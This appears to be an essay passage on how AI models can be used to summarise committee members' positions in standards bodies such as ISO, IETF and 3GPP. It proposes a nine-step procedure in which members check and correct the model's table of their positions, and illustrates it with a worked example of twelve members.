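In ISO, every member is an organisation, and its position usually comes from a committee of national experts. Suppose four national bodies vote on a draft, and each consults nine experts who decide by majority. In three countries the experts favour the draft by five to four, and in the fourth all nine oppose it. The draft passes an enquiry ballot with 75 percent of the national votes in favour and 25 percent against, although only 15 of the experts support it and 21 oppose it. The statement "Three national bodies support the draft" is correct, but readers cannot infer from it how much support the draft has among those countries' experts.

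A committee may also lack the consistent ranking that theory requires of a member. Its majority preferences can form a cycle, or its majorities can accept two reasons but reject the conclusion that follows from them. If it simply forwards comments from several experts, one expert may want a clause made stricter and another may want it removed. A model used to identify the national body's "real" position may invent a compromise between the two. An abstention is also ambiguous, since the committee may have been evenly split or had no interest in the subject.

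The formal solution is to treat each national position as the output of an aggregation rule and to report the underlying votes, but secretariats seldom have them. Discussing a similar problem in their draft, Keller and Thomson warn that the apparent source of a preference may be passing on other people's preferences or a synthesis of several, and that readers should assume nothing about its origin unless the source is explicit.

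The same draft contains a rule for combining conflicting statements about one page. If any statement disallows a use, the result is "disallowed". If none disallows it but at least one allows it, the result is "allowed". Otherwise, it is "unknown". If a photographer allows AI training but the newspaper that printed the picture does not, the result is "disallowed", and a developer who receives only that result cannot tell that the photographer agreed. This loss is tolerable when the purpose is to respect the most restrictive wish, but it would be unfair to the photographer in a summary of a committee's views.

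IETF participants count as individuals, but they too may speak for more than themselves. Needham wrote "As a publisher", and Relyea supported publication because of what his customers would ask for. Nottingham rightly instructs models not to attribute such positions to an employer. The summary should still keep such wording, because "customers will want this" and "I think this is the better design" call for different answers.

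### What asking members to compare statements would fix

Defenders of the theory can reply that it does not require fixed preferences over designs. The methods for choosing a slate or a statement of common ground use members' judgments of statements, and a chair can collect those directly by asking members which of two sentences comes closer to their view. Members see the final wording of both sentences, so the options are at least known and the same for everybody.

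This answers several of the objections. The sentence can include a condition or a reason, as in "Publish only with a warning" or "Publish, because customers need a reference, although hybrids are better". Relyea could pick the second without anyone classifying him as for or against hybrids. A member torn between drafts A and B may easily give top marks to "A is safer and B is easier to deploy, and I cannot choose between them", since someone who cannot compare two designs may still be able to compare two descriptions of their own view. Asking the question also elicits a view from a member who has merely been silent.

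Members can manage pairwise comparisons if the list is short. Sixteen statements form 120 pairs, but a member whose answers are consistent can rank all sixteen by answering at most 49 questions. This saving relies on inferring some comparisons from others, so it depends on the member's preferences being complete and consistent, which is in doubt. If a member answers "neither", the chair has to ask about more pairs, and should not force a choice just to complete the ranking.

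Gaps that remain after the questions also weaken members' formal protection. Under the proportional veto core, six members out of 30 can block a statement if they all prefer the same 81 or more of 100 equally likely alternatives to it. Suppose five of them prefer the same 82 alternatives, while the sixth prefers 62 of those and cannot compare the other 20 with the statement. The six then agree on only 62 and cannot block the statement, even though none of them prefers it to any of the 82. The other five cannot block it on their own either, because they would need to agree on 84.

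Asking members direct questions does little to prevent insincerity. A member who exaggerates an objection in an email can also rank a moderate statement last. Direct questions also don't solve the problem of constructed preferences, because the choice and order of the statements may influence the answers. A chair can detect some of this influence by asking the same question in two forms, but if the answers differ, there may be no correct answer.

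Members' answers also go out of date. A comparison made before AIPREF's September draft appeared, or before four large companies announced their support for Kelley's proposal, is evidence only of what the member preferred at the time. Each substantial change to the text requires new questions, and the members with the least time will drop out first. Getting an answer takes longest when a member is itself a group. An IETF participant can compare two sentences in a minute, but a national body has to consult its experts, and an immediate reply from its delegate would give the chair only the delegate's opinion.

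## What procedure would keep a summary close to what members hold?

A chair who cannot rely on a model's reading of the archive can still ask members whether that reading describes their positions correctly. In the procedure below, a model reads and sorts the archive, and members check the result. Standards bodies and researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but the full sequence is only a proposal.

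### Nine steps

| Step | Failure it guards against | Tried or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and the draft version | Carrying an old position over to a changed text | In use: an ISO ballot concerns one fixed draft |
| 2. Extract each member's claims, with a quotation and a link | Relabelling or merging objections | Tried in part: Bernstein listed names and quotations when he counted the second ML-KEM last call |
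| 3. Publish the list of issues and let members amend it | Leaving out the decision itself, or another issue that members care about | Tried in policy Delphi studies, described below |
| 4. Fill in a table of members by issues | Dropping conditions, or reading silence as agreement | In use at 3GPP, where companies write their own rows |
| 5. Repeat the reading with other models and another order of messages | Errors that depend on one model or one order | Only in research |
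| 6. Let each member correct their own row | Misreporting that readers of the summary cannot detect | Tried informally, as when Bellebaum corrected Wouters's list |
| 7. Choose the short summary by a published rule and quota | Letting the writer decide which camps to mention | Only in research |
| 8. State whom the summary counts | Figures that nobody can check, such as "roughly 7/10" | Tried: Wouters named all 30 participants in the adoption call |
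| 9. Leave the declaration of consensus to the chair, with a route of appeal | Treating a summary as a decision | In use |

The table in step 4 allows four entries: support, object, accept if, and no stated view. An "accept if" entry has to include the condition in the member's own words. The table has no "neutral" entry because a summariser could use it for members who are silent, indifferent or torn. When a new draft appears, the old entries keep their dates and version number, and the secretary asks members again about the clauses that changed.

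The secretary can give the model norms like those in Nottingham's ietf-skill package for the extraction. The model should also record who replied to each objection. In step 3, members may add an issue or split one in two, but nobody may remove the decision itself from the list.

Step 5 comes before the members' check so that the secretary can flag the cells where the models differ. The secretary should compare the reasons as well as the verdicts, because the models in Najera and colleagues' test differed mainly on the reasons. An entry can be wrong even when the models agree, because they can share a mistake.

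The committee should publish the rule for the short summary before anyone sees the table. The quota should follow justified representation, and objections should go in a separate list with no quota. The price audit can then check the short summary against the confirmed entries.

The last step mostly restates existing rules. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, updated in 2026, tells participants not to let AI replace their own decision-making. ISO/IEC also have separate appeal procedures for decisions of a technical committee and of the technical management board. Members need a quicker way to correct a wrong cell, without having to appeal.

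### A committee of twelve

Suppose 12 members are writing a standard for outdoor gas sensors. The secretary asks, "Should draft 3 go to ballot?" and publishes three issues: the cold test at −10 °C required by clause 7, the user-replaceable battery required by clause 9, and the ballot itself. A model reads the messages and produces this table.

| Member | Clause 7: test at −10 °C | Clause 9: replaceable battery | Send draft 3 to ballot |
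|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | Support | Support |
| 2 | Support | Support | Support |
| 3 | Support | Support | Support |
| 4 | Support | No stated view | Support |
| 5 | Support | No stated view | Support |
| 6 | Accept if it also tests at −30 °C | Support | Accept if clause 7 changes |
| 7 | Support | Object: price | Accept if clause 9 goes |
| 8 | No stated view | Support | Support |
| 9 | No stated view | Object: price | Accept if clause 9 goes |
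| 10 | Support | Object: price | Accept if clause 9 goes |
| 11 | Accept if it also tests at −30 °C | No stated view | Accept if clause 7 changes |
| 12 | No stated view | No stated view | No stated view |

The committee has already agreed that the short summary may contain up to four statements, so with 12 members the quota is 12/4 = 3. Each statement must either accept the draft unchanged or deal with a single clause. The secretary keeps adding the statement that suits the most members not yet represented, until no statement suits three of them. The single-clause condition rules out sentences such as "The draft needs more work", which members could accept for incompatible reasons.

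Applied to the uncorrected table, the rule gives this first summary:

> Six members would send draft 3 to ballot unchanged. Three would accept it without clause 9, because replaceable batteries raise the price. Member 3 has replied with cost figures.

The two members who want a colder test are too few for a place, so their condition appears only in the list of objections.

This summary misreports members 5 and 9. Member 5 wrote, "Happy with clause 7, and with a ballot, if the test also runs at −30 °C." The model quoted this only as far as "ballot", omitting the condition. Member 9 wrote, "Once users open the housing, who has checked that it still keeps water out? I can't support a ballot until somebody has. A redesign later would be expensive." The model mistook the last sentence for the objection.

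Suppose a second model, reading the messages in reverse order, records member 9's concern about water, which the first model missed, but drops member 5's condition, as the first model did. The secretary can flag member 9's cell because the two summaries differ there, but the other error goes unnoticed until member 5 reads the row. Both members send corrections.

| Member | Clause 7 | Clause 9 | Ballot | Member's note |
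|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accept if it also tests at −30 °C | No stated view | Accept if clause 7 changes | "You cut my sentence in half." |
| 9 | No stated view | Object: may leak after a battery change | Accept if a leak test passes | "My point was water, not price." |

Three members now want the colder test, which earns it a place. Only two still object to clause 9 on price, so neither that objection nor member 9's has enough support alone. The secretary therefore drafts a sentence that all three might accept, asks them, and gets their agreement. The final text reads:

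> This summary counts all 12 members' positions, as of 27 March, on whether draft 3 should go to ballot. Five members (1, 2, 3, 4 and 8) would send it to ballot unchanged. Three (5, 6 and 11) object that the test is not cold enough and would accept the draft if clause 7 also tested at −30 °C. Member 2 replied that few laboratories can test at that temperature, and member 6 maintains the objection. Three others (7, 9 and 10) would not send the draft to ballot yet with clause 9 in it. Members 7 and 10 object that replaceable batteries raise the price, and have not responded to the cost figures member 3 gave in reply. Member 9 objects that the housing may leak after a battery change, and nobody has replied. Eleven members have confirmed their rows; member 12 has stated no view and did not reply.

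The corrections moved only one member out of the group that supports the draft unchanged. The change to the last line matters more. In the first summary, member 3's cost figures looked like a reply to everyone who objected to clause 9, but in the final text the chair can see a technical objection that nobody has answered. An IETF chair would need the group to address that objection before declaring rough consensus, and an ISO committee would at least have to respond to it.

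The final text also helps identify what to ask next. None of the five supporters has said whether they would accept a test at −30 °C. If all five would, eight members could accept the same draft, and a successful leak test might add a ninth.

### What older methods already do

The closest existing practice is at 3GPP. In 3GPP's *FL summary#1 on overview of 6GR air interface* (2025), a moderator from NTT Docomo proposed studying a scalable design for 6G, with basic features for all devices and add-ons for some. Companies filled in 29 rows with a verdict and a comment. Eighteen rows contained a plain "Y", but Samsung and Ericsson, among others, used the comments to ask for changes. Other verdicts included "partly", "OK in principle" and "Slightly N".

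The moderator then revised the proposal and marked the add-ons for further study. Futurewei changed its answer from "partly" to "Y". ZTE, the only company that had entered any kind of no, wrote nothing under the new version, so a reader cannot tell whether the change satisfied it. A "not yet confirmed" entry for ZTE would at least have shown that its position on the new version was unknown.

In *Guidance and asking to delegates and feature leads*, Hiroki Harada, a vice chair of the group that discussed the 6G design, asks 3GPP's summary writers for much of what the final text above contains. For a controversial proposal, Harada asks them to record who opposes it, the main concern and its justification, and what the opponents could accept. Harada also asks them not to base proposals only on the number of supporting companies.

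Murray Turoff introduced the *policy Delphi* in 1969 and published an account of it in 1970. A conventional Delphi study puts questions to experts over several rounds and usually seeks agreement. A policy Delphi looks for the strongest opposing views, on questions where Turoff thought there were no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". His chapter in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975) describes six phases:

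1. Formulate the issues.
2. List the options.
3. Collect initial positions.
4. Find the reasons for disagreement.
5. Have the group evaluate those reasons.
6. Reconsider the options.

Usually 10 to 50 people take part anonymously before a committee meets. They rate options for desirability and feasibility on scales with no neutral point, but can always answer "no judgment". Anyone can suggest different wording for an item, and the organisers add that version as a new item because votes are very sensitive to wording. This resembles letting members amend the list of issues.

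Turoff describes a 1968 study whose organisers kept every comment in full. He found the resulting volume painful to read, which is a reason to limit the table to one quotation per cell. Another of his examples, a study in San Mateo County, California, showed where about 80 local people disagreed but did not explore why. He warned that if organisers leave a strong minority view unexplored, the dissenters often drop out and the final report shows an "artificial" consensus.

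Anonymity helps people speak freely, but in a standards body the chair often has to ask a particular objector whether a new text solves the problem. The ratings are also open to doubt. *Delphi Critique* found that conventional Delphi studies fell short of professional standards for questionnaires, including those on sampling and reliability. A committee that asks every member has no sampling problem, but the same member might still answer differently a week later.

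Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed *issue-based information systems* in 1970, which divide a debate into issues (questions), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against each position. In the sensor example, "Must users be able to replace the battery?" is an issue, "yes" is a position, and "the housing may leak" is an argument against it. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built a software version, gIBIS, in the late 1980s.

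Such a map makes unanswered arguments easy to find, and the list of objections and replies above follows the same idea. But the map is organised by argument, so it might not show that member 9 had a different reason from members 7 and 10, or that member 5's support was conditional. Classifying every remark by hand is also slow. A model can do much of that work but may misclassify remarks, as it did with member 9's.

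ISO comment tables preserve the members' words and the committee's response, usually clause by clause. The *Template* for the disposition of comments from Kantara, a digital identity organisation, has a similar layout. It requires a working group to review and acknowledge each comment, but not to adopt it. The template has a column for whether the group accepted the comment, but none for whether the commenter thinks the response addresses it. Adding that second column would be the easiest improvement a secretariat could make.

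In ISO/IEC ballots on new projects, a national body's vote against starting a project counts only if the body gives a justification, but the secretariat may not judge whether the justification is valid. A summariser should treat objections the same way.

The most recent proposal came out of a dispute at AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry. *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior* (El-Nakhal, 2026) reproduces much of the exchange. A co-chair complained of repetitive messages, possibly written with AI, opposing a policy on naming groups of networks. Ben Roberts suspected automated accounts, and said that he and others had used Claude to analyse the list.

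On 24 July, Lu Heng replied that moderators should act against duplication, flooding and unsupported claims, whoever or whatever drafted the message. He proposed a web page with each disputed clause in the centre and the arguments for and against on either side. An AI would keep a running summary, group repeated arguments and identify new ones, and every classification would remain "visible and appealable". He thought a basic prototype would take a day to build, but he did not mention an existing one.

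Lu's design would handle repetition well. But like Kunz and Rittel's, it is organised around arguments, and it does not mention members confirming their own positions. It also does not specify who would hear the appeals.

### What the procedure costs

Checking three cells takes a few minutes, but a real dispute may have a dozen issues and several drafts. Turoff reported that the second questionnaire in a policy Delphi was typically five to ten times as long as the first, because participants added so much material. Harada advises summary writers against requests that overburden delegates and only repeat earlier arguments. Members with little time will check less, so errors in the summary of their positions will last longer.

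It is better to send every member a short message with their own row and quotations, and to mark the row "unconfirmed" if no answer comes. Asking only the members whom the model records as objecting or setting conditions would take fewer messages, but in the sensor example it would have missed member 5, whom the model had recorded as a plain supporter. National bodies need longer to answer, but they could check their rows during the eight weeks they already have to disagree with a secretariat's proposal to proceed without a meeting.

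Members are also worse off when they cannot see what has happened to a comment. In *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA*, van Kesteren (2011) complained that comments to one W3C group disappeared into a committee and came back weeks later. Readers also need time to follow the work. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Standards Transparency* that outsiders can have access to every document and still not know which ones matter or where the active discussion is. If 12 members spend ten minutes each on their rows, the total is two hours, which is reasonable for a disputed ballot but too much for a routine edit.

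Some members may use corrections to reopen settled points, so the secretary should separate a correction of the record from a change of mind. Member 5 can restore the missing half of a sentence at any time. If member 2 now wants a colder test too, the secretary adds a dated entry to the table and keeps the old one. Neither change automatically reopens an earlier decision. W3C similarly requires staff to publish every Formal Objection, even withdrawn ones.

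W3C's HTML working group discussed when new information should reopen a decision. One participant suggested requiring at least three independent, established participants to say they would have decided differently had they known. Paul Cotton, a chair, answered that W3C's process left the judgment to the chairs. That was the better rule for technical objections, since a threshold of three would shut out a single engineer who had found a real flaw. The process Cotton quoted also counted comments from people who had kept quiet in a meeting, perhaps to consult colleagues or for cultural reasons. A late comment may therefore be a member's first real opportunity to state a position. W3C's *Draft Updated AG WG Decision Policy* allows for this by treating meeting resolutions as provisional until the group has had a call for consensus.

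The table can also look more precise than it is. "Five, three and three" looks like a vote, but the five may include people who hardly care, and a group of three may include the only maker of a component. The 3GPP verdicts suggest that members want more options than yes and no, but a seven-point scale would add precision without recording their reasons. It is safer to keep the conditions in words, give names instead of percentages, and avoid adding up entries across issues. A secretary who cannot fit a position into one of the four entries should leave the quotation unlabelled.

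The loss of useful ambiguity is harder to prevent. If somebody had added the issue "Do a website's terms override its preferences?" to a table for AIPREF, members who had accepted the neutral phrase about applicable laws would each have had to answer or visibly decline. Members should be free to confirm their own vague wording, and the secretary should not press them to clarify it unless the decision depends on the answer. Even so, a blank cell beside a direct question attracts attention, which may undo some compromises. A chair who knows that an agreement depends on a phrase's ambiguity has a good reason not to run the procedure on that clause.

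Named rows are unsuitable where a body keeps its ballots secret. Removing the names may not be enough, because three issues with four possible entries each allow 64 patterns, so a member in a group of 12 may be recognisable from their row. Conditions in a member's own words are even easier to recognise. The secretary could let members check their rows privately and publish only the objections, reworded with the objectors' consent, but the chair could then no longer see which views go together.

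In ISO and IEC, confidentiality also limits the choice of model. The ISO/IEC guidance bars participants from putting confidential material into tools without a suitable licence, or any ISO or IEC content into AI tools they have acquired for themselves. Its non-exhaustive list of acceptable uses includes transcribing meetings and translating drafts, but not summarising members' positions. A secretary should ask whether summarising is allowed before starting, and both the first and second models need a licence.

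Whoever runs the model still has considerable power, because they write the prompt, draft the list of issues and decide which objections count as the same. Turoff saw similar dangers in how the organisers of a policy Delphi edited comments, neglected items and arranged the results. He recommended having at least two organisers to check each other, and said the one who knew the subject should not be committed to a side. A standards committee could appoint one person from each side of the dispute, and publish the prompt, the model's version and the history of every cell. Anyone could then repeat the reading in the IETF, because its archive is public.

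Anyone whose objection the secretary has merged with another should also be able to separate it by stating a different reason or a different change that would resolve it. Member 9 could do this in one sentence. On an open list like AFRINIC's, a flood of accounts could abuse this right by inventing a hundred slightly different reasons. The chair would then have to decide which differences were real, and give reasons that the objectors could appeal against.
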